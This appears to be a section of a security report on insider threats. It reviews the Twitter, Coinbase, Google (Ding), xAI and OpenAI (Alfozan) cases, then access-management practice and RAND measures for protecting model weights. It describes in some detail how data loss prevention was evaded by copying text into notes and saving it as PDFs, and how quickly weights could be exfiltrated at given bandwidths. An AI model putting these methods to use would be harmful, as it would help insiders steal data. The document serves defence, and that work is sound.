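In 2014 and 2015, two employees of Twitter (now X) looked up users' private details on behalf of Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo managed relations with prominent users in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the service running. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, neither man's job required access to users' private information, but Twitter's systems let them see it. Alzabarah looked up more than 6,000 users in about six months. Some were critics of the Saudi government, and a phone number or IP address could help identify them.

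Western intelligence officials reportedly alerted Twitter in late 2015. The company suspended Alzabarah that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. In 2022, a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Twitter could have removed both men's access to private details without hindering their work.

Cutting access enough to prevent the July 2020 takeover of Twitter accounts would have been harder. Hackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the IT department and sent them to a fake login page. The first employees they deceived couldn't use the account tools, but the hackers used those employees' logins to read internal pages and learn more about Twitter's systems. They then deceived staff who did have the tools, took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others, and posted a scam that brought in about $118,000 in bitcoin.

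New York's financial regulator, which oversees some of the cryptocurrency firms whose accounts the hackers hijacked, reported on the incident that October. It found that Twitter had limited the tools to employees with a business need, but more than 1,000 people still qualified. An access review would presumably have let most of them keep their access. Twitter could have reduced the danger more by splitting up the tools, so that someone who hides abusive posts couldn't also change the email address on an account, or by requiring a second person to approve changes to prominent accounts.

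At Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, criminals bribed customer support workers outside the United States to copy customers' records. The records covered about 69,000 people and included names, addresses and images of identity documents, which the criminals wanted to use to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. Coinbase disclosed the theft in May 2025, after the criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. It refused to pay, and estimated that the theft would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

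Support workers need to see only the records of the customers they are helping. Coinbase said its monitoring had already caught some workers viewing data without a business reason. A tool that showed a record only while the customer had an open request would have enforced this limit in advance. A bribed worker could still have copied the records of customers who got in touch, but more slowly, and the criminals could not have chosen their victims.

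### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, went through a full trial, so the evidence in his case is better tested than the evidence against other accused AI engineers. Google hired him in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. He took secrets about the design of those data centres, including the specialized chips, the way Google connects them into supercomputers, and the software that distributes work among them. These secrets would help a competitor build the machines for training models, but unlike stolen weights, they would not provide a working model.

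According to the original March 2024 indictment, summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding copied data from Google's source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop. He then converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal account on Google's cloud service. He uploaded more than 500 files this way between May 2022 and May 2023.

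Copying the text into Apple Notes first let him evade Google's data loss prevention system, software that looks for confidential material leaving a company's network. Such systems often recognize a protected document by its label, its origin or a digital fingerprint of the file. Text pasted into a new note loses its label and record of origin, and the new file has a different fingerprint, which is probably why the method worked. Uploading to a Google service may also have helped, since that would look less unusual at Google than at most other companies.

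In June 2022, about three weeks after Ding's first upload, the head of a young Chinese technology company wrote to him about becoming its chief technology officer. He went to China that October for almost five months and took part in fundraising meetings for the company. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, which proposed to build software for training large models. The company wrote in one document that "we have experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and that it needed only to copy and improve the platform.

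Ding also hid an absence in December 2023. While he was in China, another employee used his badge to enter a Google building. Badge readers, like login systems, check only the credential, so he appeared to be at work. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the other employee as one of his former interns.

Google locked him out of its network in late 2023, after it learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in China. Its own controls had not exposed him in the roughly 19 months since the first upload, and more than half a year had passed since the last upload in the original indictment. If he had kept his business plans private, Google might have taken much longer to discover the uploads.

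### Whether Ding's job gave him the files

According to the indictment, Google gave Ding access, as part of his job, to confidential information about its hardware, its software platform and the models they supported. He did not break into anything or use a colleague's account. Writing the software that runs a data centre requires knowing a good deal about the machines in it, so his job gave him access to much of what he took.

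Much of it was also open to people without such a job. Ding's lawyers said at trial that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that the company labelled confidential material inconsistently. The defence had an interest in stressing that figure, but if it is roughly right, Google was treating these documents much as OpenAI later treated the code in its shared repository. Tighter limits would have kept most of those people out, but Ding would still have been among the few with a good reason to read at least some of the documents.

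Broad access also let his lawyers argue that Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, which American law requires before it protects a trade secret. The jury evidently disagreed, but a company that gives broad access to its secrets will face the same argument whenever it takes a thief to court.

In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts: seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. For the espionage counts, added in 2025, prosecutors relied on his application to a Chinese state-sponsored talent programme. His lawyers maintained that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

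On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding still copied hundreds of files over almost a year without being stopped, which raises doubts about Google's defences at the time.

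Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports a fine of $2,500 and restitution of nearly $190,000. Prosecutors had said the theft undercut a decade of Google's work. An appeal is pending. One case can't establish how courts will treat such thefts, but an engineer weighing the risk now has a fairly mild punishment as an example.

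### xAI's accusations against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li helped develop and train Grok, xAI's chatbot. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25, three days before he resigned to take a job at OpenAI. xAI also alleged that he had renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying, and that he had recently sold about $7 million of xAI stock.

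In early September 2025, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Judges issue such orders quickly to prevent harm while a case continues, and in this one Lin did not rule on whether Li had stolen anything.

Nothing in xAI's account suggests that Li had access he shouldn't have had, because the files concerned the kind of work xAI had hired him to do. Closing his account on the day he resigned would not have prevented the copying, which he had allegedly finished by then. xAI says it found the transfer on August 11, 17 days after it happened, by reviewing logs from its security software. Google took far longer to catch Ding. xAI's discovery came too late to keep the files inside the company, but early enough to ask a court for help before Li could settle into his new job.

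### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, is accused of obtaining secrets that he could not access through his account. Prosecutors say he hid an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, and a jury has not yet heard the evidence.

Alfozan, a Saudi national and U.S. permanent resident, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder in a meeting room on September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's relations with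 governments. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room or join those meetings.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes an FBI agent's affidavit about how the engineer allegedly chose the room. According to the affidavit, about six weeks earlier he asked an AI agent that OpenAI provides for its staff which meeting rooms held six or more people and which ones hosted important meetings, and then where outside partners usually met. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026) adds that he asked about building addresses and calendars.

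An internal assistant that checks its user's permissions would probably have answered all these questions, because most employees need to find rooms and see when they are free. Each answer is harmless by itself, and no access review would treat permission to see room sizes as excessive, but a spy could use the answers together to decide where to put a microphone. The questions left a record, which investigators used afterwards. OpenAI had not told Fortune, Gioino's magazine, whether anyone noticed the questions before the recorder was found.

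The affidavit connects Alfozan to the recorder mainly through cameras and computer records. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the room on ten days in September. Between September 24 and 30, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to work out how to build an encrypted recorder. The complaint does not charge her. OpenAI put a camera in the room after the discovery, and on October 5 it filmed him looking behind the television. That day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second circuit board of the same kind.

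Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, but this rule did not physically prevent others from entering, and Alfozan walked in on October 5. By then, OpenAI may have deliberately left the room open in the hope of catching someone. However, whoever planted the recorder had entered before OpenAI had that reason to leave it open.

It is less clear what Alfozan may have obtained. OpenAI couldn't recover or decrypt any files from the recorder's memory card. Prosecutors have since said that his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Many of these recordings may involve trade secrets. If the recorder was installed on September 28, it can't have made the earlier recordings.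 They might have come from another hidden device, or from a phone at meetings Alfozan was allowed to attend. If he used a phone at those meetings, limits on entering rooms would not have prevented the recordings.

Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. OpenAI has said it found no proof he took source code or customer data. Both statements could be true, because the files could have been something else, such as research plans, and photographing a screen leaves no trace in the computer's records.

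### The alleged Saudi connection

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage or said what he meant to do with the recordings. They have described his contacts with Saudi Arabia mainly to argue that he might flee. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that he was in frequent touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in the kingdom. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested.

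He also had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, three days after his arrest. His wife and son left without him the day after the arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked. His lawyers say that the family bought one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he had an interview for US citizenship in November. They also say that the official is his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to a Chinese news report on a Wall Street Journal story.

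Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first refused to release Alfozan. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover the whole bond. At the October 19 hearing, Tse asked whether the Saudi government would repay Alfozan if he fled and lost his bond, as Ortutay and Marcelo (2026) report in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*.

On November 24 Tse changed his mind and set a bond of $1 million. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan would have to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He would put up half the bond himself and three old friends would guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted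 finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, citing his communications with Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3. The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, before Judge Chhabria, who also tried Ding. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November Chhabria said he was concerned that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should.

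If the jury convicts the engineer, it will have found that he secretly recorded his employer, which is serious for OpenAI whether or not a foreign government backed him. Such backing matters more for placing him on RAND's scale, which ranks state-backed insiders above OC3. The published evidence doesn't settle whether he had it.

### How many of these cases tighter permissions would have stopped

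The table takes the accusations against Li and Alfozan as their accusers state them.

| Case | Needed or excess access | Way out | How the company found out | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, Saudi agents | Excess: neither job required users' private details | Details passed to Saudi contacts | Reported warning from intelligence officials | About a year |
| Twitter, 2020 takeover | Needed by the staff whose logins the hackers stole | Hackers used the tools directly | Fraudulent posts appeared in public | About a day |
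| Coinbase | Needed for customers asking for help, excess for the rest | Bribed workers copied records | Monitoring caught some workers, then a ransom demand arrived | Up to about five months |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Largely needed, though many documents were open to most staff | Notes saved as PDFs and uploaded to a personal account | He presented his start-up to investors | About 19 months |
| Xuechen Li, xAI (alleged) | Apparently needed | Files copied to personal storage | Review of security logs | 17 days |
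| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Neither: he had no authority to enter the room | Hidden recorder, uploads and photographs | Staff found the recorder | Two days for the recorder, perhaps a month for other recordings |

Tighter permissions would probably have prevented one of the six cases, in which Saudi Arabia's agents at Twitter looked up users' details. Saudi Arabia might then have tried to recruit an employee whose job required access to those details, but it would have had fewer people to choose from, and Twitter would have had fewer to monitor.

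Narrower access would have reduced the harm in the 2020 Twitter takeover and in the Coinbase and Google cases, without ruling it out. The Twitter hackers would have had to deceive one of, say, 100 people instead of one of 1,000, and might have gained a weaker tool. At Coinbase, the bribed support workers could have copied only the records of customers who contacted them. At Google, Ding might have lost access to the documents that his own work didn't require, but nobody has published a breakdown of the files showing how many there were.

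Tighter permissions would have done little to prevent what Li and Alfozan allegedly did. Li needed the information for work, and the recorder would have captured executives' conversations regardless of which files its owner could open. To keep a microphone out, OpenAI would have needed to lock the room or search it regularly.

Nobody has publicly traced any of the six cases to permissions left over from an earlier job. The excess access at Twitter and Coinbase came from how the tools were designed, and at Google from a decision to let most of the company read technical documents. Ding, and allegedly Li and Alfozan, moved company files to personal online storage. A company can block such transfers for everyone without working out who needs which file. Ding's notes show that the block has to cover new documents as well as the originals.

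## Cutting access back to what is needed

A company with thousands of accounts can't narrow everyone's access at once. It has to find out what access people have and which of it they use, group what they need into roles, and remove the rest. It then has to keep excess access from building up again by setting end dates on sensitive access, reviewing what remains, and closing accounts when people leave. It also needs a way to grant emergency access when the limits are wrong.

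### Listing accounts and finding unused access

A company can't remove access it doesn't know about, so it starts by listing its sensitive assets and every account that can reach them. *Principle of least privilege*, guidance from the New Zealand government's CERT NZ, includes in this list service accounts and people who can reach a system's data without going through its user interface.

Such lists usually fail because they are incomplete. If a research cluster's logins are separate from the company's central system, its accounts may never reach a reviewer, and the review will still look finished. Martin (2017), in *Importance of Recertification Completeness in the Control Environment*, therefore argues for a separate check that reviews cover everything they should. For example, the company can export the accounts directly from each system and look for any missing from the central list.

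The next step is to compare the permissions each account holds with the ones it has used. An unused permission may still be needed, so reviewers ask the holder about it before removing it. Permissions that are needed but rarely used are good candidates for access on request, because having to ask would rarely inconvenience their holders.

Companies should remove the most dangerous unneeded permissions first. *Permissions on the Loose* reports that 18.8 percent of the serverless applications it covers had unneeded permissions that could be used to gain more, and that 12 applications had unused permissions that could help an intruder avoid detection.

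### Roles, attributes and why roles multiply

Under role-based access control, a company assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. If 100 engineers each need the same 50 permissions, granting them one by one takes 5,000 entries. Defining a role takes 50 entries, and assigning it takes 100. A reviewer can also judge much more easily whether someone is a training engineer than whether they need each of 50 cryptically named permissions.

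Roles work less well when people with the same job need slightly different access. Suppose one of the 100 engineers needs to read an extra storage area. If an administrator adds that permission to the role, 99 people get access they don't need. If the administrator creates a new role for the one engineer, the company has another role to maintain. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, notes that roles grow both in size and in number as these choices are repeated. Defining a role for every combination of ten teams, four job types and three levels of sensitivity already produces 120 roles, and the bank that was trying to simplify access ended up with 11,000.

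Attribute-based access control avoids some of this by replacing fixed bundles with rules about the person, the resource and the circumstances. In Groll's example, a hospital lets anyone with the job title "nurse" and a night shift open patient records at night. An AI company could let people read an evaluation's results only while the staff directory assigns them to that evaluation. Once the directory shows that they have moved, their access ends without anyone having to revoke it. But the rules depend on accurate records. An intern whom the hospital mistakenly lists as a nurse can open the patient records, and a researcher who changes projects informally keeps the old access until someone updates the directory.

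Role mining is a way to design roles from existing data. Software searches a table of people and their permissions for sets of permissions that many people share, and proposes each set as a role. This is quicker than interviewing every team, but it can build privilege creep into the new roles. If 40 of 50 engineers still have access to a project that ended last year, the software will probably put that access in the engineers' role, and the other ten will get it too. The company can instead mine records of which permissions people use, but it will then miss permissions that people need once a year. The proposed roles also have to make sense to someone who knows the work.

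In research, the people who know the work may not understand the access system. *R-What?*, by Brostoff, Sasse and colleagues, describes a tool built to help scientists write role-based access rules for the people they work with at several sites. The scientists had trouble understanding both how the rules were structured and what should go into them.

Good roles also get worse as jobs change and administrators make hasty edits. Kern (2026) observes in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* that researchers have studied extensively how organizations should first design their access rules, but have done little work on how to maintain them. If a company pays for a large redesign of its roles but assigns nobody to maintain them, it will probably need another redesign.

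### Removing access, and the NSA's attempt

A company can remove excess access one item at a time, or it can cancel a whole class of access and make people reapply. Making people reapply removes more excess access, because holders have to justify keeping it instead of someone else having to justify taking it away. But it also removes more access that people or programs turn out to need. It is safer to suspend permissions for one small group at a time, so that an administrator can restore them within minutes, and to delete them only after a trial period.

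Some people can give up access in exchange for something less dangerous. CERT NZ gives the example of a chief information officer who wants an administrator's account to monitor what is happening, and suggests sending them alerts and reports instead.

After Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013, the NSA used reapplication as part of a programme of 40 security measures. It wanted fewer privileged users (those, such as system administrators, with more access than normal work on a system requires) and fewer data transfer agents (staff who may move files on removable media). The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the measures and found that the NSA had carried out two effectively and two partly, and had failed at three, including both reductions.

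The NSA's first problem in cutting back access was that it had no reliable list of who had it. It had tracked its privileged users in a spreadsheet that it no longer had, and its list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In the summer of 2013, it took privileged access away from a group of users and made them justify getting it back. In early 2014, it made everyone who wanted to transfer data apply again. The agency reported a reduction both times, although it had no reliable earlier figures to compare with.

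The number of privileged users then rose and was still increasing in 2016, while the number of data transfer agents rose steadily for at least a year. The inspector general said the NSA should have treated the number left after reapplication as the starting point for cuts. An NSA official told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. The agency later asked the auditors to describe this as urgency following a serious breach.

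The auditors accepted that the NSA had removed privileged access from administrators who didn't need it and had sorted the rest into tiers by task. The later increases don't prove that excess access returned, because the agency may have needed more administrators, and it told the auditors that its requirements changed daily. The counts are redacted in the public version of the audit, which Government Executive covered in *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* (2017), so outsiders can't judge the size of either change. Even so, the NSA couldn't show that it had made a lasting cut, despite having unusually strong reasons to make one. A company that repeats the exercise needs to save a dated count of privileged users before it begins, set a target based on the work to be done, and count again every few months.

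### Access that expires

Just-in-time access helps keep unneeded privileges from building up again, because each grant expires unless someone renews it. A manager or an automatic rule can approve requests.

An illustrative example shows how much depends on renewals. Suppose that two of a person's entitlements go stale each month and that all grants last 30 days, expiring together. If the person renews no stale grants, there are at most two just before each expiry date. Now suppose that the person renews a share r of the stale grants without thinking. If there were S stale grants just before one expiry date, there will be rS + 2 just before the next. The number settles when S = rS + 2, which gives

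S = 2/(1 − r).

| Share of stale grants renewed without thought (r) | Stale grants just before expiry, after one year | Stale grants just before expiry, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 | 24 | No limit |

This is the earlier accumulation formula with renewal in place of review, counted just before the clean-up instead of just after it. Expiry therefore helps only because people may let a grant lapse when they would never have bothered to cancel it. That advantage disappears if renewing takes one click and approvers agree to everything.

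Requiring too many renewals is likely to raise r. Someone with 40 grants that expire monthly faces 480 renewals a year and will soon stop reading them. Expiry dates are therefore best suited to sensitive access, and each grant should last as long as its task. A six-week training run will fail if its permission ends after 30 days, and the engineer who has to restart it will ask for a permanent exception.

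The Frontier Model Forum recommends that AI companies avoid static or persistent credentials, and CERT NZ suggests just-in-time access for privileged accounts. Neither cites measurements of how well these practices work, so the case for them rests mainly on the reasoning above.

### Reviewers who approve everything

Access that doesn't expire needs regular review. Groll's dissertation includes a case study of one quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, or about 84 each. They approved 93.9 percent of the entitlements, removed 1.2 percent and left 4.8 percent undecided.

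*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten access-management specialists, most of them consultants, estimated that 22.8 percent of entitlements in medium-sized and large organizations are excessive. If the same was true of the European company, its reviewers removed only about 5 percent of the excess. At that rate, the person in the expiry example would end up with nearly 40 stale grants. The estimate is an informed guess, and Baumer works for a company that sells review software, but a removal rate of 1.2 percent would be adequate only if the true share were very low.

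Some of the approvals were wrong. Groll and his co-authors trained a model on each reviewer's decisions, using facts about the employee and the permission. They then had the other reviewers' models vote on each decision, giving more weight to models trained on similar cases. Among 36,181 decisions about one large application, this method flagged 33 approvals, and people who knew the company confirmed that 30 were mistakes. The researchers had set the method to flag only the clearest cases, so 30 is a minimum. In one case, a manager had marked two employees' permissions for removal because both had left the company, while a system administrator who didn't know they had left approved four of their other permissions.

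To test whether the design of the review form affects the results, Baumer and colleagues had 102 students review 160 permissions in an imaginary marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive, and a one-page description of the teams' work gave enough information to identify them. One group saw "accept" already selected for every permission, another saw "reject" already selected, and a third had nothing preselected.

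| Preselected answer | Average time | Share approved | Share of the approved permissions that were excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

Preselecting "reject" made students remove more permissions, including more that people needed, so their choices were no better. More encouragingly, all three groups removed most of the excess. But real managers, unlike the students, don't get a page explaining who needs what, and they have to deal with an angry colleague if they remove the wrong permission. Changing the buttons may therefore improve reviews less than showing managers what each permission allows, when its holder last used it and which project it was for.

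Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions can also fail. When one insurer required a written reason for each decision, one reviewer typed question marks in every box. Some organizations that need only one review a year hold four, in case too few managers take part in any one of them, but this gives busy people more forms, which they may ignore.

Removing access whenever a reviewer makes no decision would have more effect. At the European company, reviewers left nearly four entitlements undecided for every one they removed. Some were probably undecided because a reviewer was ill, so the company would have to warn the people affected and name a substitute reviewer before removing any access.

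### Leavers and emergencies

The approvals for the two departed employees show why a company shouldn't rely on reviews to close accounts. The staff records system should trigger closure on the last working day. Companies often record contractors elsewhere, so the process has to cover them too. The company also has to cancel the leaver's keys and tokens, and find new owners for their folders and service accounts.

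Closing a departing employee's account does not stop them from using other accounts whose passwords they know. In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company, 19 of whom were worried about how it managed access. One said that five or six people who had left the business or moved within it still had a password. To shut out those who had left, the company would have had to change that password after each departure or give each person a separate login.

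A company can use audited break-glass access for emergencies. *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, 2017) surveyed hospital staff and proposed letting every user of a medical records system take a single action with full permissions, while the system notifies a senior doctor or security officer.

Emergency access turns into ordinary access if nobody follows up. A named person has to check each use soon afterwards, and the permission should end when the emergency does. If engineers use emergency access every week for the same task, they probably need a normal permission for it. Emergency access in an AI company also shouldn't grant full permissions, even for one action, because that action could be copying a model's weights. It should let engineers restart a failed system without letting them take the most valuable files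 out of it.

### Whether tighter access slows research

Researchers can reasonably object that they often don't know in advance which document or dataset will matter, so limiting them to what they already need may keep them from discovering what else they need. Each request also interrupts their work, and some won't bother to ask. Los Alamos reorganized around implosion within weeks partly because many of its scientists already understood the problem. A month's delay caused by access limits may harm a company more than a theft would.

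The second part of the objection is that people who can't get access borrow someone else's. Thirteen of the employees in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues described staff using colleagues' accounts because their own took too long to set up. One newcomer got access after about four months, shortly before leaving the team. The interviewers hadn't asked people to admit breaking rules, so others may have chosen not to mention it. In *How Users Bypass Access Control*, Bartsch and Sasse (2012) also analysed 118 people's experiences at a multinational, quite possibly from the same interviews. They blamed much of the trouble on how the company decided on and made permission changes.

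Borrowing logins seems to be even more common in hospitals. Of the 299 medical staff who answered the survey by Hassidim and colleagues, 220 said a colleague had given them login details. The survey reached an estimated 2,500 people, mostly online, so those who answered may not be typical. Such figures can also be too low. In another hospital study, *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most of the staff interviewed denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened.

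A borrowed login undoes much of the work described above. The borrower's name doesn't appear on any list for review, the access doesn't expire when the borrower changes teams, and the logs attribute the borrower's actions to the account's owner.

In the hospital study, all 45 residents (trainee doctors) had received someone else's login, compared with 38 of 66 nurses. Interns and students were especially likely to say that they had no account or that their permissions didn't cover their duties. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that nurses had less trouble because regulations list the tasks they may perform, which makes it easier to match permissions to the job, while doctors' duties are more open-ended. Researchers at an AI company also have open-ended duties, so the problem may be worst among them.

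The best reply to the objection is to apply strict limits only to a short list of assets, such as the full weights of unreleased models, where a day's delay does much less harm than a theft. Researchers get ordinary code, documents and computing time by default from their first day. They can get temporary access to most other things within minutes, through an automatic rule or an approver on call, and the company tracks how long people wait. Bartsch and Sasse likewise recommend simple procedures for changing permissions, and suggest that organizations treat password sharing as a sign that something is wrong with their access rules.

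This answers the second part of the objection better than the first. Most of the borrowing in these studies came from missing accounts, slow approvals and permissions that didn't fit the job, which a company can fix without opening its most sensitive files to everyone. None of the studies measured discoveries that people failed to make, so we don't know how much strict limits hold back research. The reply also depends on keeping the list of restricted assets short, and every team has a reason to think its own work belongs on it.

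The approach works better for model weights than for algorithmic insights, because many of those insights are in code and documents that the company would open by default.

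## Keeping insiders from copying model weights

Programs load model weights constantly, so a company can't block all access to the files. It has to work out who needs to read the files directly and who only needs to run programs that read them.

### Who needs the full files

| Work | What the program does with the weights | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reads and changes them, and saves checkpoints | To start, watch and restart the job |
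| Inference (running a trained model) | Loads them and returns answers | To send prompts and read the answers |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) | Reads and changes them | To supply data and see the results |
| Interpretability (studying how a model works inside) | Reads them and the values the model computes | To examine many small parts, often by trial and error |
| Setting up a new data centre | Copies every file | To start the copy, but not to open it |
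| Running the cloud provider's machines | Nothing | To repair and manage the hardware |

Hardly any of the people in the table need the full weight files, though almost every program does. Interpretability researchers are the hardest to restrict because they can't always tell in advance which part of the model they will want to see. RAND noted in 2024 that popular interpretability and debugging software gives its users full access to the weights. Cloud staff have no reason to read the weights, but they work on the machines that hold them.

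### Fewer copies, and use without copying

At SL2, RAND's benchmark still allows the whole development team to use the weights and doesn't require the company to track every copy. The company must keep all copies encrypted and on servers, never on laptops, and must either block copies that break these rules or search for them regularly. It must also log each access.

At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make further copies. OpenAI's late discovery of an overlooked checkpoint in July 2026 shows why this matters.

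RAND also requires SL3 companies to put an interface between people and the weights, and suggests three designs. One offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. For inference, a user sends in text and gets text back. For fine-tuning, a researcher sends in data, gets the model's final result, and sends back a correction that the system uses to adjust the model. Reviewers have to consider what someone could do by calling a function many times. Even if a function returns only one weight, a short script could call it a trillion times and rebuild the model.

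Another design lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits how much data they can take out. The last design puts the weights on an isolated computer in a room where phones and drives are not allowed. Researchers can work freely there because they can leave with only what they remember or write down. This suits interpretability research well, but it costs more and is hard to offer to many people.

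RAND suggests letting at most 100 people use the limited-output design, 50 use the isolated room and 20 copy the weights, and giving nobody permanent access. Like RAND's other numbers, these limits are judgments.

Insiders can misuse a model through a restricted interface, but the company can cut off their access, which it can't do once they have copied the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets a program send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. Nobody took any weights, so the contractors could no longer use the models once Anthropic closed the route.

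### How long a copy takes

Limits on outgoing data are useful because model weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabit a second, an insider can copy it in about 4.4 hours. If only 1 gigabyte can leave each day, the copy takes about five and a half years, by which time the model will probably be obsolete.

A thief may not need to copy the whole file. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will keep only four bits of each weight instead of 16, because models still work fairly well that way. It adds that for some models, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The last column below uses RAND's example limit for SL4, which allows data equal to 5 percent of the weights' size to leave each year.

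| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 gigabyte a day | At 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 2,000 days | 20 years |
| Four-bit version | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 500 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 125 days | 15 months |

RAND therefore recommends setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

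The limit also has to cover everyone's combined output. RAND suggests letting approved researchers each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 40 years to copy the four-bit version of this model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. The total allowed would be 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 percent of the full model's size, far above the 1 percent a year that RAND gives elsewhere as an example of a total limit.

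At SL4, hardware enforces the limit on every continuous connection, such as a cable that can't carry more. An administrator could change a software setting from home, but would have to visit the building to change the cable.

Limits on outgoing data work much less well for a popular product. If a company's models write 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) a day for customers, at about four bytes each, they produce about 400 gigabytes of legitimate daily output, nearly enough to hide the four-bit version of the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would prevent theft with little inconvenience, and others thought they were useless and would harm ordinary work. The first view is more convincing for research machines that send out small results, and the second for machines that serve the public.

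Limiting network traffic doesn't stop an insider from copying weights onto a portable drive, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. RAND's SL4 measures therefore include removing or sealing unneeded USB ports and banning phones, laptops and drives near the machines.

### Two people for each sensitive action

Some people have to copy the weights, for instance to a new data centre. Two-party authorization lets an engineer request such a copy but not start it alone. At SL3, RAND requires several people to approve each request, including a senior executive such as the head of security. Their approval covers only a set number of copies.

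The same rule has to apply to the software that guards the weights, or an engineer could reprogram it. RAND requires two people to approve changes to that software, with no emergency command or direct access to the files that would bypass approval. At SL4, it also requires a wait of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls two employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

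Two-party authorization works best when few people can approve. Suppose each authorized person has a 1 percent chance each year of turning against the company or losing control of their account, independently of the others.

| Authorized people | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
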